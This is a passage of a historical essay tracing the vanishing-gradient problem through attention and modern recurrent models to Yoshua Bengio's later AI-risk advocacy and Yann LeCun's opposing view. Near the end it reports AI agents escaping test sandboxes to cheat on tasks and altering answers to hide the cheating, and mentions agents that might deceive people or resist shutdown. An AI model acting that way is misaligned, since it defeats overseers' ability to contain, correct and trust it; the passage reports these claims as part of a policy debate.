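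They tested networks with one to six time scales on the 2-Sequence task, using sequences of up to 100 steps. Networks with more time scales had lower error on the longer sequences. The gradient still decays exponentially, but more slowly, so the length of the dependencies the network can learn grows in proportion to its delays. Hochreiter points out in *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions* that networks with longer delay lines also need more parameters.

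Exploding gradients have a simpler remedy. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio proposed in 2013 to rescale the gradient g whenever its length exceeds a threshold θ:

if ‖g‖ > θ, replace g by θ·g/‖g‖

Clipping with a threshold of 5 shrinks the gradient (30, 40), which has a length of 50, to (3, 4). This keeps the gradient's direction but prevents a single huge step from moving the weights far from a good region. The 1994 argument still applies, because clipping does not change small gradients or the balance between recent and distant inputs. For vanishing gradients, Pascanu and his co-authors added a separate penalty that pushes the network to preserve the size of the error signal as it travels back. The penalty works against contraction, so a network that fully satisfies it cannot also settle into an attractor.

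Other researchers returned to improving the optimisation method. *Learning Recurrent Neural Networks with Hessian-Free Optimization* (2011) applied a more powerful method based on curvature to recurrent networks without gates. Like the pseudo-Newton methods of 1994, the method takes larger steps in flat directions.

### Deep networks without loops

Deep feedforward networks do not have to store a bit over time despite noise, so their Jacobians do not have to contract. Choosing better initial weights can be enough to keep their gradients from vanishing.

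Glorot and Bengio calculated how initial weights affect the gradient in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (2010). If a layer has n inputs and n outputs, and its units are in the nearly straight part of their activation curve, passing the gradient back through the layer multiplies its variance by n times the variance of the weights. A common rule at the time drew initial weights between −1/√n and 1/√n, which gives a variance of 1/(3n). Each layer then cuts the gradient's variance to a third, and five layers cut it to 1/243. They proposed a weight variance of 2/(inputs + outputs), which keeps the factor close to 1. On a task of recognising simple shapes, this reduced the error of a tanh network with five hidden layers from about 27% to 16%.

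Rectified units followed a year later, in a paper by Glorot, Bordes and Bengio. A rectified unit outputs its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise, so its slope is 1 whenever it is active. Residual networks (2015) added each layer's input to its output, which gives the gradient a path back that leaves it unchanged, much as the LSTM cell does.

### Attention

All these recurrent networks have to squeeze the past into their state. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio dropped that requirement in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014). Earlier neural translation systems read a sentence into one fixed list of numbers and produced the translation from it. The new system keeps the state hⱼ for every source word. Before producing output word i, it computes a weight αᵢⱼ for each source word and forms the average

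cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼhⱼ

The attention weights are positive and add up to 1. An error at the output can reach any source word through this one weighted sum, whether the word is three positions away or fifty. A word with a weight near zero still gets little gradient, but distance no longer causes this.

In English-to-French translation, attention raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 17.8 to 26.8 for otherwise similar networks. But it requires more memory and computation, because the system has to store every state and compare each output position with all of them. When a network compares every position in a sequence with all positions in the same sequence, as in the transformer, a 2017 design without recurrence, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the sequence's length.

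### Linear recurrent networks and state tracking

This cost has revived interest in recurrent networks, whose state stays the same size however long the sequence is. Many recent ones, including state-space models such as Mamba, update the state linearly:

hₜ = Aₜ·hₜ₋₁ + Bₜ·xₜ

When there is no tanh between steps, a computer can process the steps in parallel during training. The error signal is multiplied only by the matrices Aₜ, and designers can keep the eigenvalues of these matrices close to 1 so that the signal lasts.

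Within a layer, this does mean giving up robust latching. Suppose two different states stand for "yes" and "no". As long as the inputs are the same, each step multiplies the difference between these states by Aₜ. It does the same to a disturbance in that direction, so a matrix that preserves the bit also preserves the noise. The tanh neuron avoids this because its curve bends, which lets it shrink small disturbances around 0.89 while keeping 0.89 and −0.89 apart. Losing robust latching may matter little for text, where "noise" mostly means irrelevant words that a gate can learn to shut out.

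Zucchet and Orvieto showed in *Recurrent neural networks: vanishing and exploding gradients are not the end of the story* (2024) that gradients that last a long time create another difficulty. Suppose a state follows hₜ = λhₜ₋₁ + xₜ, with independent random inputs of variance 1. The typical sensitivity of the state to λ is the square root of (1 + λ²)/(1 − λ²)³, which is about 16 when λ is 0.9 and about 500 when λ is 0.99. A tiny change in λ alters the output more when the memory is longer, so a step size that suits one value of λ is far too large for another. Zucchet and Orvieto found that rescaling the inputs and expressing λ in a form that allows finer steps near 1 both help.

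Bengio returned to the subject in *Were RNNs All We Needed?* (2024), with Leo Feng and others. They simplified the LSTM and a related network, the GRU, until both could train in parallel. Their minimal GRU is

hₜ = (1 − zₜ)·hₜ₋₁ + zₜ·h̃ₜ

where the gate zₜ and the new content h̃ₜ depend only on the current input. At 512 steps, training was about 175 times as fast as for the ordinary GRU. But a gate that cannot see the state cannot close because the cell is already full. Stacking layers makes up for some of this, since higher layers see the states of lower ones. On a task of copying selected symbols, accuracy rose from 37% with one layer to 99.5% with three.

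Parity is harder for these models. A linear network can solve it by keeping one number and multiplying it by −1 for each 1 in the input, but Mamba and the minimal GRU only allow factors between 0 and 1. In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2025), Grazzi, Siems and colleagues proved that linear networks with only positive eigenvalues cannot solve Parity at every length with finite precision. When they extended the range to between −1 and 1, Mamba learned the task. *Mamba-3* (2026), by Lahoti and colleagues, also solves Parity by letting the state rotate, since half a turn changes its sign.

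Other tasks require more than a change of sign. To follow five objects as they swap places, a network has to mix the numbers in its state. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal argued in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) that models like Mamba with a fixed number of layers cannot do this for arbitrarily long sequences, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. *DeltaProduct* (2025), by Siems and colleagues, builds Aₜ from several reflections. One reflection can swap two objects, so four are enough for any rearrangement of five. Reflections preserve length, so the gradient neither vanishes nor explodes.

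These solutions track a state without correcting errors in it. If training produces a factor of −0.999 instead of −1, less than 0.005% of the stored number remains after 10,000 flips. The 1994 neuron, by contrast, could hold its bit indefinitely under weak noise.

Nonlinear recurrence has also become more practical. *ParaRNN* (2025), by Danieli and colleagues, treats all the steps of a nonlinear network as one system of equations and solves it in parallel by repeated approximation. They trained variants of the LSTM and GRU with 7 billion parameters that predicted text about as well as transformers of similar size. In *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models* (2025), Gonzalez and colleagues showed that such methods converge in few rounds when small disturbances in the network die out, and slowly when the network is chaotic. The contraction that makes gradients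 vanish therefore also makes a nonlinear network easier to run in parallel.

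## What Bell Labs left in Bengio's later research and public positions

### Bengio's own view of the 1994 paper

Bengio was still publishing on recurrent networks thirty years after the 1994 paper. When an interviewer asked which of his group's ideas he was proudest of, he began with the study of long-term dependencies, which he said people still don't understand well enough. He made the same complaint again in November 2022, in a podcast interview with Daniel Bashir for The Gradient.

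In slides from the same month, Bengio concludes that "negative results can be very important" because they can drive later research. His example is the 2014 work on attention, which he says bypasses the problem of learning long-term dependencies in recurrent networks.

Bengio has also explained attention without mentioning the 1994 paper. In ACM ByteCast (2024), a podcast of the Association for Computing Machinery, he starts from how people translate. A translator keeps a pointer to their place in the document and looks at the next few words, rather than reading the whole document and then writing the translation from memory. The two explanations are compatible, but Bengio drew the link to 1994 eight years after the attention paper, so the link is better evidence of how he sees his career than of what he and his co-authors had in mind in 2014.

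Bengio's later research on credit assignment continues the 1994 work more directly, since it addresses essentially the same problem. In the 2018 Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yoshua Bengio*, he said he had recently studied credit assignment over very long time spans, which means working out which much earlier events contributed to a result. He thinks that brains can do this, that nobody knows how, and that artificial networks would benefit from the same ability. His slides cite a paper from that year, *Sparse Attentive Backtracking*, which describes a method that uses attention to select a few past states and sends the training signal directly back to them. Bengio and Frasconi had already used the term "credit assignment" in the title of their 1993 companion paper.

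Bengio also traces his experiments with rectified units to vanishing gradients in deep networks, saying they grew out of his work with Glorot on why such networks are hard to train. In the 1990s he had assumed, like most researchers, that backpropagation needed smooth activation functions, because a rectified unit has a slope of zero for all negative inputs. He tried rectified units because they resemble biological neurons, and was surprised that they trained better.

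Bengio says that he wasn't thinking about depth in the 1990s and that his interest in it began in the early 2000s. This suggests that his interest in deep networks didn't come from Bell Labs, although LeCun's convolutional networks there already had several layers.

Bengio's defence of small test problems fits the 1994 paper well, although he does not attribute it to his time at Bell Labs. He argues that small problems let researchers reduce a failure to something they can grasp intuitively, that they learn faster from experiments that take hours than from ones that take weeks, and that a university group working this way doesn't have to compete with Google or Facebook. The paper's latching task made a failure easier to understand in this way, although it proved too easy for ranking training methods.

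### The neural language model

In the interview that Facebook AI published in 2019, LeCun says that Bengio began using neural networks to model language in the mid to late 1990s, while he was still collaborating with the Bell Labs group.

A language model gives a probability for each possible next word. The usual method at the time was to count how often short runs of words occurred in a large collection of text. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are a trillion possible runs of three words, so most sensible ones never appear in the collection. This is an example of the "curse of dimensionality", in which the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables, too fast for any amount of data to cover them all.

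Bengio and his co-authors presented a different method in 2000 and published the full version in 2003 as *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*. Each word has a vector, a list of perhaps 50 numbers, and training adjusts these vectors together with the weights of the network. The network reads the vectors of the last few words and computes a score s for every word in the vocabulary. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

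P(next word is v) = exp(s_v) / Σᵤ exp(s_u)

The sum runs over all words u in the vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the training text contains "the cat slept on the sofa" but no sentence about a sleeping dog. Because "cat" and "dog" occur in similar contexts elsewhere, training tends to give them similar vectors. The network's output changes smoothly with its input, so it also gives "sofa" a reasonable probability after "the dog slept on the". The vectors for 10,000 words hold only 500,000 numbers.

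This network has no recurrent state and reads only a fixed number of words. Like the 1993 handwriting recogniser, it avoids the vanishing gradient problem described in the 1994 paper instead of solving it.

LeCun's remark is good evidence that the work on language overlapped with the collaboration, but not that the idea came from Bell Labs. Bengio traces that idea to work with his brother Samy in the late 1990s, when they used neural networks to represent the joint probabilities of many variables. He then extended this approach to sequences of words. In ACM ByteCast, he credits Hinton with the underlying idea that a pattern over many numbers should represent each concept, with similar patterns for similar concepts.

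The Bell Labs connection seems to have mattered more for how the idea spread. Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston took it up at NEC Labs, where they worked with Bottou, Bengio's former colleague from Holmdel. LeCun says Bengio's work influenced their 2008 paper, which used a single neural network for several language tasks. Other language researchers were sceptical at first, but in 2018 the machine learning conference where the paper had appeared gave it an award for lasting influence.

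### Running a laboratory

Outside research, Bengio credits Bell Labs most directly for what he learned about supervision. In the Gradient interview, he discussed what he had learned from LeCun and Larry Jackel about being a research adviser.

In *Q&A with Yoshua Bengio* (Taylor, 2018), Bengio recalls that when he started his own group, he was the only person at the Université de Montréal working on machine learning, had no senior colleague to mentor him, and said yes to every student who approached him. He relied on people he had worked with as a postdoc and contacted Hinton and others in Toronto. He doesn't mention Bell Labs by name there, but in the IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Industry Leaders in Signal Processing and Machine Learning*, he says that his postdocs at MIT and Bell Labs widened his circle of collaborators, and gives LeCun as an example. His later cheque-reading papers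 with LeCun support this.

Bengio also told Taylor that in the 1990s he used some of the money from company contracts to pay for longer-term basic research. Companies were interested in neural networks, and the Canadian funding system encouraged professors to work with industry. He doubts that anyone expected him to use the money this way, but says that the system invited it by underfunding basic research.

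Bengio attributes the arrangement to Canadian funding rather than the example of Bell Labs, though it looks a little like the mix of research and product work at Holmdel. He has mixed feelings about the result. He worked on many applications in the 1990s and now thinks he spread himself too thin. Hinton got him to concentrate on what mattered, through long-distance conversations during Bengio's first decade as a professor.

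As the laboratory grew, Bengio turned his own funding into a common pool so that students could start projects with one another or with other professors. He argues that collaborations work when people share interests and talk regularly, and that formal agreements can feel "like a prison". His collaborations with LeCun, Simard and Frasconi fit his description of what works, though he does not cite them as examples.

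### What Bengio now argues about AI risk

Since 2023 Bengio has become one of the best-known scientists warning that AI could cause a catastrophe. His technical proposal is "Scientist AI", a system designed to understand and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. In his 2025 talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he contrasts it with AI agents, which act to achieve goals and may deceive people or resist being shut down if that helps them succeed. A Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail for agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability was too high.

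One objection to Scientist AI is that customers want AI that does things. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, Bengio says newer research extends the design so that an honest predictor can become a capable agent and keep its safety guarantees. Critics doubt the guarantees would hold in practice. They also argue that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter, because leading models are improving so quickly and cost so much to match.

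Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in 2025 to build such systems. According to his essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), the governments of Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to the work that month.

Bengio's political proposals concern independent checks on AI developers. On 23 September 2026, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train as well as to deploy. He wants proof before training because he thinks a dangerous system can do harm before its release. He also called for licences, compulsory liability insurance and a shared system for reporting incidents. In October, he and Hinton joined about 400 scientists in an open letter calling for an international AI regulator and for companies to make AI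 security breaches public (Nichols, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026).

In the October essay, Bengio asks researchers who put safety first to leave the companies building the most powerful models. He argues that safety work inside these companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the goal of releasing the next model. He rejects the argument that a company must race because a rival or China would otherwise get there first, since he thinks none of them is prepared to build such systems safely. He concedes that people who stay have far more information and resources than outsiders, which is the main argument against leaving. If the most cautious employees leave, those who remain may also be less inclined to object. Bengio also has an interest in the outcome, because he says LawZero and similar groups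 are short of people.

### The origin of these views

Bengio dates his change of mind about AI risk to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Before that, he writes, he played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face that his life's work might do harm, and he told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote. He says in ACM ByteCast that he had expected AI to take at least ten years, and perhaps several decades, to master language. He knew that larger networks trained on more data predicted the next word better, but he had not expected this to produce a machine that could hold a conversation.

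Bengio's slides from 28 November 2022, two days before the release of ChatGPT, describe AI as a tool and list dangers such as surveillance, autonomous weapons, unemployment, manipulation, discrimination and the concentration of power. They do not list loss of control over AI. By 2026 it was one of the three global threats in his UN speech, alongside misuse and the concentration of power.

Bengio was already concerned about the dangers of AI before ChatGPT. In an interview with the IEEE Signal Processing Society, apparently from 2021 or 2022, he said that he had felt a duty to work on the ethics of AI for five or six years, and that society might need to deploy powerful technologies more carefully and perhaps more slowly. He also said that the gap to human intelligence was still great and that scaling up would not be enough to close it, but ChatGPT later changed his estimate of how long that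 would take.

Bengio doesn't mention Bell Labs in the UN speech or in the October essay's account of this change. Two connections are possible, but both are conjecture. The 1994 paper showed that a training method can fail for a reason that more careful tuning won't remove, and this could have influenced his current view that nobody knows how to train powerful systems to stay under control. His year in a corporate laboratory could also have taught him to distrust companies as judges of their own products, though that fits poorly with his gratitude to LeCun and Jackel.

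### LeCun's opposite conclusion

LeCun worked in the same group for longer than Bengio, and the two shared the Turing Award and, in 2025, the Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering (LeCun and Manyika, *Learning Abstractions*, 2026). LeCun nevertheless rejects Bengio's view of catastrophic risk. He has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026).

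LeCun gave his reasons in Seoul on 12 October 2026, as 박 reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (2026). He called an AI takeover science fiction and said that present systems are not clever enough to control humanity. In his view, they mostly reproduce existing human knowledge outside mathematics and software, and developers can adjust language models so that they don't give dangerous answers. He expects AI to improve gradually in many fields and doesn't expect a system powerful enough to dominate people to appear suddenly. LeCun now chairs AMI Labs, which he founded after leaving Meta, and wants to build a new kind of AI that understands its surroundings and predicts what to do next.

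LeCun's exception for mathematics and software is large. AI research consists mostly of those two activities, and the cyberattacks that worry Bengio require only software skills. A system could therefore be dangerous, or speed up the development of its successors, without the understanding of the physical world that LeCun thinks it should have.

Bengio and LeCun also interpret the incidents of 2026 differently. In the UN speech, Bengio said that AI agents had escaped containment to cheat on tasks, launched cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. LeCun blames leaks in sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test agents (Constantin, *'I think he's completely deluded'*, 2026). A leak, which better engineering would close, can explain how an agent got out but not why it would hide what it had done. The concealment is the part of Bengio's account that matters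 most for loss of control, but concealment during a test does not by itself show that humanity is in danger.

LeCun and Bengio both compare AI with aviation. LeCun said in Seoul that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. Bengio wants governments to license advanced AI as they license aviation. So they agree that standards can make a dangerous technology safe, but Bengio says AI companies have no convincing technical solution to the risks they admit, while LeCun treats the remaining work as ordinary engineering.

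Bengio and LeCun disagree about AI risk, so their shared time at Bell Labs is unlikely to explain Bengio's position. Hinton, who shares Bengio's concern, was not in the Bell Labs group. Michael Jordan, who hosted Bengio's other postdoc at MIT, sides more with LeCun. In Cerf's 2026 interview, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, he calls superintelligence a science-fiction term and says that fear of it does harm when it dominates public debate.
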